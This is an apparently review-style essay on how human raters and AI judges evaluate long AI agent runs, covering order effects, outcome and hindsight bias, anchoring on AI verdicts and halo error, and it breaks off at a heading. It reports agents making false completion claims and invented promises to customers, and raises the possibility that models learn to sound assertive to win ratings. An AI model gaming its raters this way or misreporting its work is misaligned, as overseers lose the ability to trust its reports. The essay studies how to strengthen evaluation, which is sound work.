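Ratings of conversations are the closest evidence available from people, and they don't point clearly towards recency. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, had 51 users put their own questions to 25 people who imitated an AI search system. After each dialogue, users rated the replies one by one and then the dialogue as a whole. Chu and colleagues calculated an overall score for each dialogue as a weighted sum of ratings of the individual turns:

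overall score = sum over turns of (weight of turn × satisfaction with turn)

They then checked how well different weights predicted which of two dialogues the same user had rated higher. Predictions were better when early turns had more weight. Position also improved predictions more than the other two features they tried, the length of a reply and how satisfying it was.

Early turns may have deserved the extra weight that makes this look like primacy. Satisfied users received an average of 3.15 replies and dissatisfied users 2.62. In a dialogue this short, the first reply often contains most of the answer, and later ones may only add detail. An agent run, by contrast, usually begins with preparation and ends with the result.

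*SENSE-7* (2025) covers 695 longer conversations with real AI systems, averaging 10 turns, in which people rated the AI's empathy turn by turn and overall. Overall ratings were 1.14 standard deviations lower when a conversation contained a "poor" turn. That fits the idea that one bad moment has a large effect, but conversations with a poor turn may also have been worse throughout. The comparison doesn't separate early poor turns from late ones, so it can't show whether late ones weigh more.

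*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of rating chatbots. It notes that primacy and recency effects can combine to favour the beginning and the end over the middle, and that recency is stronger when people judge immediately. In the experiments, crowdworkers and chatbots exchanged six messages each. Choosing between two replies at every turn detected changes in quality during a conversation well, while comparing whole conversations worked better for subtle differences that became visible only after several turns. The experiments tested how well each method distinguishes chatbots, and had no reference score to show whether the overall ratings gave the ending too much weight.

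### What carries over to agent runs

Rereading a run should reduce the part of the recency effect that comes from forgetting. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students could replay a video of each run and inspect it screenshot by screenshot. The effects that Murphy and colleagues found after a delay and that Steiner and Rain found over several days should also be smaller when someone reads and rates a run in one sitting.

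But the tools help only if raters use them. *PADMÉ* (2026) had raters compare pairs of agent conversations in which the tool results stayed closed until clicked, and told them that most pairs didn't require opening these results. That saves time and may be sensible when the question is narrow, but raters can end up reading much less of the record than is available to them.

Skimming could lead raters to give too much weight to either late or early events. A rater who jumps to the final answer and reads backwards until something looks wrong will overweight late events because they are the only ones the rater has seen. A rater who reads the first 40 steps carefully, forms an opinion and skims the rest will overweight early events. Fatigue seems to encourage the second habit. Smith cites a study in which students who had just taken an exam showed more primacy than rested students when they judged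 a job applicant. Raters may therefore show a different order effect on the last runs of a long session than on the first.

Interruptions seem to favour recency. In another of Smith's frisbee experiments, viewers did an unrelated task halfway through the clips, and the primacy effect gave way to recency. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an older experiment by Miller and Campbell that used the transcript of a court case. The second side had an advantage when people read it a week after the first and judged immediately, while the first side had an advantage when people read both together and judged a week later. A rater who reads half of an agent's log on Monday, finishes it on Tuesday and scores it straight away is in the situation that favoured recency.

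The rating task may also affect how much late events weigh. Smith describes a study by Lichtenstein and Srull in which people read a long list of statements about someone's behaviour and judged how likeable the person was. Early statements had more influence (primacy) when people only gave a judgement, and late statements had more (recency) when they first had to recall as many statements as they could. Many annotation schemes for agents require a written rationale, which could also give late events more weight if raters write it from memory before choosing a score. There is less reason to expect this if they have to go back and cite specific steps.

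Sequential updating is the strongest reason to expect raters who can reread to still show recency. The students in Highhouse and Gallo's experiment showed recency without a long delay, and being able to scroll back doesn't help a rater who doesn't think to reconsider an opinion. Agent runs are also complex, which encourages people to update their opinions as they go. Even so, the experiments on long and complex material are too few, and their results too mixed, to establish whether early or late events weigh more. Order probably affects many ratings of long runs, but a developer who always corrected for recency could make some ratings worse.

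### When a late mistake should count for more

Raters are sometimes right to give a late mistake more weight. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file at step 12, notices, and restores it at step 15. In another run, the agent deletes the file at step 148 and stops at step 150. Only the second run leaves the customer without the file, so a rater judging the result should score that run much lower.

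Late mistakes are more likely to be serious in this way because the agent has fewer steps left in which to repair them. In the pilot study by Qi and colleagues, agents repaired more than half of their errors. A rater who knew only an error's position would have good reason to worry more about a late one. But a rater with the full record can check whether the agent repaired the error, and should then judge it by its consequences. In the Florida trip, a rater who made a recency error would give the agents too much credit for the late correction to the food allowance and too little blame for the earlier mistake about lodging.

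How much an event should count also depends on what the rater is asked to judge. If the question is how carefully the agent worked, a deletion counts against the agent even if it later repaired the damage, because it still took a risk. Two equally careless deletions should then count about the same, whether they came early or late. If a form asks only for "overall quality", one rater may judge the result and another the conduct, and the rater who judges the result will appear to favour late events without having made an error.

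Appraisal researchers could mostly isolate the effect of order by showing the same lectures in a different order and comparing the overall ratings, because a good lecture on Tuesday doesn't undo a bad one on Monday. Steps in an agent run usually depend on earlier steps, so moving one changes what it means and what it causes.

Some runs do have parts that researchers could reorder. For example, an agent might handle ten unrelated customer requests in one session and make an unrepaired mistake in one of them. Researchers could put that request second for half of the raters and ninth for the other half, and change nothing else. Raters who weigh the requests properly would give both versions the same overall score. Raters who update with w = 0.3 from a starting point of 0.5 would give about 0.97 when the mistake comes second and 0.78 when it comes ninth, a difference that a modest experiment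 could detect. The researchers would have to hide any automatic verdict on the session, since knowing the result can alone change ratings.

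## Knowing the result or another verdict before rating

People tend to rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if nobody could have predicted it. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died. They knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the outcome added nothing to the case for or against operating. Students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count in such ratings.

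Outcomes can be good evidence when a rater lacks other information. A supervisor who doesn't know what an employee knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign that something went wrong earlier. A rater with an agent's full log has less need of the result. Suppose that in each of 100 runs, an agent chooses an option that works 90% of the time over one that works 80% of the time. About ten runs will still fail, and a rater who judges by results will mark the better choice as a mistake in all ten.

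Being told a result also changes what people report about how the work was done. This is called the performance-cue effect. In *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975), Staw had groups of three students estimate a company's sales and earnings. He then told each group, at random, that it had finished in the top or bottom 20%. Students told that their group had done well described it as more cohesive and more motivated than students told that theirs had done poorly.

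Martell and Willis (1993), in *Effects of Observers' Performance Expectations on Behavior Ratings of Work Groups*, found that outside observers were also more willing to report effective behaviour when they believed a group had done well, whether or not the behaviour had occurred. As an invented example, suppose a checklist has ten good behaviours that occurred and ten that didn't. An observer who expects good work ticks eight of the first ten and four of the second, while one who expects poor work ticks six and two. Both tick four more behaviours that occurred than behaviours that didn't, so by that measure they tell the two kinds apart equally well, but the first credits the group with twelve good behaviours and the second with only eight. By analogy, a rater who knows that an agent's code passed its tests might tick "the agent checked its work" without having found the check.

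No published experiment seems to have tested either effect on people rating agent runs. Researchers could easily test the effect of knowing the result by giving two groups of raters the same log, telling one group that the hidden tests passed and the other that they failed, and comparing the groups' ratings of the agent's conduct.

### When an AI judge sees what happened next

The closest controlled test, reported in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), used AI judges rather than people. Coding agents had to find which files to change to resolve a reported issue, and an AI judge picked out the step to blame in each of 70 runs. The judge model and its instructions stayed the same, and the only difference was whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring.

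When the model knew the outcome, the step it blamed moved later in 59 runs, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. The average shift was 0.537 of the run's length, or ten to eleven steps in a run of twenty. Two other models showed the same pattern on 23 of the runs, with average shifts of 0.435 and 0.394. This differs from the recency effects in the experiments on order, which can occur when everyone has the same information and nobody knows the outcome.

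He and colleagues also give a causal argument against judging a step in the light of what followed. They define the effect of a step as

average of (result with another action − result with the actual action), given the record up to that step

One could measure how an action affects the result by restoring the agent to the moment before the step, trying both that action and an alternative many times, and comparing the results. This comparison is fair, much as in a randomised trial, because once the history is fixed, the agent's choice of action depends only on the model's random sampling and not on the difficulty of the task. But the later steps and the result depend partly on the action and partly on task difficulty and luck, so a judge who takes them into account is no longer comparing the actions fairly.

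An invented example shows how this can shift blame to later steps. Suppose 20% of runs contain an early fault and 20% contain a late one, independently of each other. A run fails if it contains either fault. Then 36% of runs fail, and 56% of the failures contain the early fault. Among failures where the rater has found the late fault, only 20% contain the early one. The late fault explains the failure, so the rater has much less reason to suspect the early step, even though the step itself is the same. A rater who stops searching at this point will miss an early fault in one in five of these runs.

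However, the experiment doesn't establish that the later choices were wrong. He and colleagues tried to find out which steps mattered by restarting agents from 190 points in 38 runs, eight times from each point. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the estimated effects was statistically reliable, so they had no correct answers to compare the judge's choices with. Those choices also weren't arbitrary. With the whole run visible, 90% of the steps the judge chose used or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps, though it favoured the later steps of this kind.

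Finding a root-cause step also requires some hindsight, because a rater has to read on to learn whether the agent repaired an error. The causal argument applies to a different question, which is how much an action changed the chances of success at the time. Some of the shift could therefore be a correction, if the judge first blamed early steps that turned out to be harmless. Even so, a shift of half a run in nearly every case is a reason to be wary of treating the two kinds of judgement as interchangeable.

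### What hindsight adds

There is direct evidence that seeing later steps can help an AI judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and then putting it in a cabinet. When the models had to act, they often put the mug away cold, because that completed the easier part of the task in a single move. The same models then judged recorded actions. They saw either the record up to the action or the whole run, without a label saying whether the run had succeeded.

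In one run, the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. One model, JEV, scored each action from 0 to 1 for how much it had helped. When JEV was also given the later steps, its score for the premature placement fell from 0.79 to 0.60, and its score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Across the successful runs in this test, its average score for the first action after such a decision point rose from 0.41 to 0.59, and the other five models' scores rose too.

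Since those runs all succeeded, the higher scores might partly reflect general leniency. Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because JEV still distinguished useful actions from useless ones in a larger set of runs. With the whole run visible, its scores averaged 0.66 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.30 for actions that changed nothing.

The wording of the question made a big difference. When Liu and colleagues asked whether the task would succeed after each action, the averages for the same two kinds of action were 0.63 and 0.58. This makes sense, because every action in a run has the same eventual result. They also used JEV's scores to train a small model, which then completed these percentages of tasks:

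| What JEV saw | Asked whether the task would succeed | Asked whether the action helped |
|---|---|---|
| The record up to the action | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The whole run | 69.3% | 82.9% |

Training on results alone had given 72.8% in earlier work. Seeing the whole run thus produced both the best and the worst of the four outcomes, depending on the question. If people behave similarly, asking raters "how well was the run going at this point?" encourages them to copy the result into every step, while asking "what did this step contribute?" makes better use of what they know.

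These runs had at most 30 actions, and it is unknown whether the benefit holds in runs of several hundred. It may also depend on what the judge already knows. Most people don't need to see the rest of the run to know that a mug must be heated before it goes into the cabinet. But a rater who doesn't know a particular database or airline policy may, like JEV, recognise a necessary step only once something later depends on it.

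### Faults that leave the result unchanged

Knowing the result does little to help a rater find a fault that didn't affect it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk, generated correct runs and then introduced one fault at a time. In one kind of faulty run, the agent issued a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. The customer was eligible, so the refund was correct and the final reply was identical to the correct run's.

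Of the 300 faults, 200 left the reply unchanged. An AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it saw was the same. When Mohammadi gave the same model the whole record and told it to check each step, the model flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

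Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference between how often a judge flags faulty runs and how often it flags the correct runs they came from. The same measure would be useful for human raters. Telling people that a run failed will probably make them report more faults, and some of those faults will be real. Unless the same people also rate matching runs without the fault, researchers can't tell whether they have become better at finding faults or merely more suspicious, as in the checklist example.

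The judge that checked each step had the full record but still missed faults. It caught only 9 of 50 runs that followed the procedure perfectly but ended with an invented promise to the customer. In one case it found nothing wrong with the steps and passed a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription nobody had mentioned. Its perfect score on the other faults is partly due to how artificial they were. In 60 runs where a model acted freely, fixed rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, and the judge flagged only 6 of them.

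### AI verdicts shown to human raters

Developers increasingly run an AI judge first and ask people to check what it found. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists reviewed criticisms that AI judges had made of customer-service and coding agents. The reviewers saw each full run and spent 20 to 30 minutes on it. Of 1,131 criticisms, they accepted 555 completely. They judged that another 289 pointed to the right place but gave poor reasons, and that the remaining 287 should not have been raised.

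The reviewers didn't approve everything. They rejected 41% of the criticisms one model produced with little reasoning, but only 16% of those it produced with more. They also agreed well with one another on 15 runs that all three reviewed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa). But all of them saw the AI's criticism before judging the step, and no comparison group judged the same steps without it. They may have accepted some criticisms they would never have made themselves, and seeing the same criticism first could also have raised their agreement.

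Another limitation is that reviewers saw only runs in which at least one AI judge had flagged an error. This saved a lot of time, but the results show only how often the judges' criticisms were right, not how many errors the judges missed. A developer who sends reviewers only flagged runs won't learn from them about errors in the other runs, however carefully the reviewers work.

Experiments on other tasks test more directly how seeing an AI's answer affects people's judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases and gave them advice from a supposed AI system, some before they made their own judgement and others after. Incorrect advice made people less accurate, particularly when it came first. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they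 see and don't adjust enough.

A thorough check of the evidence may not undo this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. After the research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group that earned $15 for every correct answer.

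The people who saw GPT-4's answers got 73% to 74% of questions right, against 75% for GPT-4 alone. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. That group was small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random, but the comparison gives no sign that seeing the answer helped. What happened during the research is worrying for agent runs, because a long log contains plenty of material that can be read as support for almost any diagnosis. A rater who rereads the log to check an AI verdict may become more convinced of a wrong one.

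Showing raters arguments for both answers may help a little. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people questioned an AI system about two-choice problems, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for each side. Overall accuracy was 71%, again below the AI's 75%, and the arguments made no clear difference. They did make people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and didn't recur in the second study, which used a different kind of help.

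#### Evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied which parts of an AI fact-checker's output to show raters who were checking the accuracy of single AI-written sentences. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident. For these sentences, different groups of raters saw different combinations of its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and stated confidence.

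Of the forms of help, only the quotations with the search results clearly raised overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's own verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference too small to be significant. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the fact-checker was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused it.

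Whether seeing an AI judge's verdict raises raters' average accuracy depends on how good the judge is. If the judge is right 60% of the time, a loss of 22.5 points on the cases it gets wrong cancels a gain of 15 points on the cases it gets right. If it is right 90% of the time and raters reach 86% on those cases, they could repeat all of its mistakes and still be more accurate on average than unaided raters. That may be acceptable if the goal is good labels, but not if the raters are there to catch the judge's mistakes, because they would catch none.

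The kind of help that worked best also changed as raters gained practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a difference, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. Results from testing an interface on new raters may not hold for experienced ones.

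It is easy to show raters a fact-checker's quotations without its verdict. The equivalent for an agent run would be a list of steps worth reading, with no explanation of what is wrong with them. Even this list isn't neutral, because a short list suggests that the fault is somewhere on it. An AI-written summary can steer attention in a similar way without giving a verdict.

### What to hide, and when to reveal it

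In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) rated runs in stages. They collected 225 runs in which teams of agents handled industrial maintenance tasks, and looked for hallucinations, which they defined broadly enough to include skipped steps and false claims of completion. An AI judge assessed every run. A human reviewer then independently recorded whether there was a hallucination, of what type, at which step and why. The reviewer compared this assessment with the AI judge's only afterwards, and recorded whether they agreed.

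On the 224 runs with complete labels, the AI judge and the human reviewer both found a hallucination in 141 and neither did in 35. The AI judge alone reported one in 36 runs and the human alone in 12, for a kappa of .456. If the reviewers had started from the AI's assessment, some of those 48 disagreements would probably have disappeared. Kappa would have been higher, but it would have been weaker evidence of whether the AI judge was right, so the moderate agreement isn't a flaw in the method. The disagreements also show which runs most need another look.

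The blinding was weaker than described. Each reviewer received the run and the AI's assessment in one file, with an instruction to ignore the assessment at first. Some reviewers may have seen it anyway, and telling people to ignore information doesn't reliably remove its influence. Software can blind reviewers better by keeping the assessment on a separate page that opens only after they submit a first answer.

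What else to hide besides the verdict depends on the question. The following arrangement is inferred from the experiments above, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole on people rating agent runs.

| What the rater has to judge | Show at the start | Reveal after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a choice was reasonable at the time | The record up to that choice | Later steps, the result and any AI verdict |
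| Which step caused a failure | The whole record and the result | Any AI verdict |
| Whether the agent succeeded | The request and the final state | Any AI verdict |
| Whether an AI judge's criticism is right | The step and its context | The criticism |

If one person answers several of these questions about the same run, the question about the agent's choices should come first, because nobody can forget a result after seeing it. Badave and colleagues report that runs were especially hard to judge when an agent used the wrong tool but happened to get the right answer. In such a run, a reviewer could rate the choice of tool before seeing the answer, then read on and judge whether that choice did any harm. Both ratings would be useful, because a habit of choosing the wrong tool may cause trouble in another run even if it didn't matter in this one.

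Stopping a rater at every step of a long run would be impractical, but a developer could pick a handful of important choices to ask about, such as deleting a file or committing to a plan. Some of these should be choices that turned out well, because otherwise being asked about a choice would reveal that it led to trouble. Hiding a run's result is also pointless if the rater knows that every run in the batch failed, as the *LongRCA Bench* students did. The students needed to know this to look for a root cause, but ratings of how carefully the agents worked would be safer in a batch that mixes successes with failures.

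Showing raters the AI judge's verdict after they have given their own answer can still be worthwhile, because it may point out something they missed. Raters should then be free to change their answer, and the developer should keep both versions. On runs with a trusted reference score, the developer can compare the two to see how often raters corrected a wrong answer after seeing the verdict and how often they spoiled a right one. If they correct 12 answers in 100 and spoil 10, the final labels are barely better than the first ones, and the raters have probably followed the judge without checking it. Raters who know that every run they see was flagged also know the judge's verdict before they begin, so the developer should mix in some randomly chosen, unmarked runs that the judge passed.

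## When one good impression colours the whole rating

A rater who knows neither the result nor anyone else's verdict can still be misled by the run itself. If an agent writes clear notes and plans sensibly, the rater may also score it higher for accuracy or caution, although tidy notes don't prove either. Psychologists call this halo error, and they have argued for a century about how common it is, how to measure it and how much harm it does.

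### From Thorndike to the critics

Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, using ratings of soldiers. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. One judge's intelligence ratings for 137 aviation cadets correlated at .58 with his ratings for leadership, .51 with physique and .64 with character. When several judges rated the same men, scores for general ability as an officer correlated at an average of .67 with scores for flying, a much more specialised skill. The textbook treats high correlations between unrelated abilities as a sign that judges distinguish poorly between them.

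Later researchers separated several ways in which this can happen. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, describe three that Fisicaro and Lance distinguished in 1990. The examples from agent runs are inferred:

- A general impression influences every score. A rater decides early on that an agent is competent and marks it up throughout.
- One prominent quality dominates. A rater admires the clear final report and scores the research behind it generously.
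- The rater doesn't distinguish the qualities properly. "Efficient" and "avoids unnecessary actions" may seem like the same question.

Clearer definitions should help most with the third of these, and less when a rater understands the questions but has already made up their mind about the agent.

By the time Cooper published his review *Ubiquitous Halo* in 1981, most researchers regarded halo as common and harmful. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) argued that each of this view's main claims was wrong or doubtful: that halo is common, that it is an error made by the rater, that it inflates the correlations between qualities, and that it does harm. They proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, mainly because halo is difficult to distinguish from real correlations between qualities.

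### True and illusory halo

Suppose raters score a batch of agent runs for planning and for accuracy, and the two sets of scores correlate at .70. Experts who study the same runs at length give scores that correlate at .40. The experts' correlation is an estimate of true halo, since agents that plan well may really be more accurate. The extra .30 suggests illusory halo, which comes from the raters.

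Without the expert scores, the .70 correlation would not prove halo error. A batch that mixes runs by a strong model with runs by a weak one might really have a correlation that high, because the weak model does worse at everything. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* credits Bingham, writing in the 1930s, with the point that some "natural" correlation is hard to separate from halo. Expert scores only partly solve this problem, because experts can make halo errors too, as Eckes and Jin point out.

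Even a reliable difference between .70 and .40 doesn't measure how wrong the raters' scores are. To see why, suppose two raters judge trajectories whose true planning and accuracy scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at .40.

- Rater C adds the same personal impression of the run to both scores. The impression has nothing to do with the run's real quality and also has a variance of 1. C's scores correlate at (.40 + 1) / (1 + 1) = .70, and the mean squared error is 1.
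- Rater D moves each true score 36% of the way towards the average of the run's two true scores. D's scores also correlate at .70, but the mean squared error is only 0.04.

Both raters show the same amount of halo by the usual measure, but C's scores are much less useful than D's.

Correlations can also be misleadingly low. If raters score each quality separately but make random errors with a variance of 1, a true correlation of .40 appears as .20. In *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings*, Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe (1990) note that several studies found observed correlations lower than the true ones. Random error is one possible reason, and it could hide a real halo effect in the same ratings.

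Using videotapes lets researchers control how strongly the qualities being rated are correlated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of tapes with widely different true correlations. These had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small. This is roughly what would happen if raters gave similar correlations whatever they watched. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) similarly found no relation between the true correlations and how much general impressions influenced the ratings.

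If this carries over to agents, halo should inflate the correlations between ratings most when an agent's qualities are nearly independent. This may often be the case, since an agent can write polished prose whether or not it has checked its facts.

Murphy, Jako and Anhalt concluded that it is "impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings". Eckes and Jin consider this too sweeping because statistical models can now flag individual raters whose scores look like halo. An experiment gives more direct evidence than these models do.

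### More halo and better ratings

*Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (Murphy and Balzer, 1986) also provides a direct counterexample to the claim that halo does harm. Two groups of undergraduates, 46 in one and 36 in the other, watched four videotapes of graduate students lecturing. They rated half of the tapes immediately and the other half from memory the next day.

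The next-day ratings had higher correlations between qualities, which by the usual measure means more halo, but they were also more accurate. Murphy and Balzer had expected ratings from memory to be less accurate. They suggested that a rater who has forgotten the details relies on a general impression, which under some conditions keeps more of the relevant information than of the irrelevant detail. Such a rater would resemble Rater D more than Rater C.

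This result doesn't always recur. In Tallarigo's experiment, the larger halo errors after a delay came with worse ordering of the people rated.

A lecturer who explains things badly probably does so throughout the lecture, so a general impression captures it. But one misread price in an agent run of 223 steps may not affect a rater's general impression, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people should rate agent runs from memory. If general impressions help with agents at all, they are more likely to help a rater choose the better of two runs than find the root-cause step.

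### Changing one quality and holding the others fixed

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made a Belgian psychology instructor seem likable to some students and unlikable to others, while trying to keep his appearance, mannerisms and noticeable accent the same. They filmed two interviews with him, each about seven minutes long. He was warm and respectful towards students in one, and cold and distrustful in the other, where he said he gave weekly quizzes because students wouldn't otherwise do the reading.

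Each of 118 students watched one version. On an 8-point scale, they rated the instructor's likability 5.48 on average in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group disliked his accent, compared with a large majority of the second.

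The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. They couldn't check his accent this way. The study is still good evidence of the strong form of halo, since the students could clearly see what he looked like. But judging how appealing someone looks is a matter of taste, and may be easier to influence than judging whether a trip is over budget.

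Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that liking or disliking the instructor had influenced their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A developer therefore can't rule out halo by asking raters whether they judged each quality separately.

### Short AI outputs

Two early papers on chatbot answers found something similar in people rating AI. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked crowdworkers to check model responses for specific kinds of error. As an attention check, they included some responses that the same model had given to a different request. The instructions said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factual accuracy, so raters should have marked these responses as irrelevant without finding more factual errors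 in them than in the others.

The crowdworkers nevertheless marked the irrelevant responses more often for factual errors and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed an early opinion of the whole response, which influenced their answers to the separate questions. This is close to the general-impression account of halo. The irrelevant responses weren't the same texts as the relevant ones, so the comparison assumes the model made factual errors about equally often in both.

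In a second experiment, they told the models to write either cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the raters. They also checked a sample of responses themselves, about 60 for each style. The table gives the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
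| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. This can't explain the crowdworkers' ratings, because it would lead them to report more errors in assertive responses, not fewer. By the researchers' count, errors were about twice as common in assertive responses as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported less than a third as many in assertive responses. The researchers' figures come from small samples, and Hosking and colleagues don't claim the figures are strictly unbiased.

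Assertive responses also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of .68. A model trained to please such raters might therefore learn to sound certain. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from a comparison of Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences, with Command 52B, which had learned from preference scores by a different method. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 was more assertive. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the training method was responsible.

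In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had more control over the errors. They used GPT-4 to write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some versions had around three major factual errors, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a mixture of flute-playing and yoga called "Floga". Other versions were correct but about half as long, or had spelling or grammar mistakes.

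Raters chose the better of two answers, and Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The choices of the 377 crowdworkers produced a rating of 1025 for full-length answers with major errors and 970 for short, correct answers. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the crowdworkers preferred the answer with major errors about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Twenty raters with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country had the opposite preference, and their choices produced ratings of 892 for the answers with major errors and 1029 for the short, correct ones.

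This could be because some raters care more about detail than about facts, so Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the crowdworkers still gave short answers with major errors 955 and short, correct answers 963, so separate scales hardly helped them tell the two apart. They also rated correct answers as more accurate when they were full-length (1056) than when they were short (963). The gap was even larger among the more qualified raters, at 1180 against 1040, but they judged far fewer pairs. Length seems to have influenced their judgements of accuracy too.

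These answers came from models that are now old, and most were only about a paragraph long. In more recent experiments, people have judged the work of agents, where an entire process can impress the rater.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people looked for errors in the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its interface shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

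#### Using the agent

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they both used the agent and judged its work. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart. Another was to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two young children would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

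The final result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three then reached the right answer.

Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer or looked further only when something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Because that participant had already seen the problem, a clearer record wouldn't have been enough to prevent the mistake.

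#### Three ways to summarise a run

The second study was closer to ordinary rating. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They saw one of three kinds of summary, alongside screenshots and the full record:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written explanation with links to the evidence
- a list of what a correct answer required, with the assumptions the agent had made

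For example, the list for the aquarium question would include the assumption that the family didn't want guest passes. The researchers made the summaries by hand. The percentages in the table match the counts in brackets.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
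| Explanation with links | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasised the process most. This fits the idea that a good impression of the process carried over to the answer. People who saw the list of requirements also did better on right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious generally.

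However, each kind of summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The difference between 39% and 65% is six verdicts, which a single wrong answer that was unusually easy to spot could produce. People also spent over two minutes longer with the list of requirements than with the flowchart and consulted the original record more often, so the extra time may have helped as much as the list did. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct verdict for some tasks.

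#### A controlled comparison

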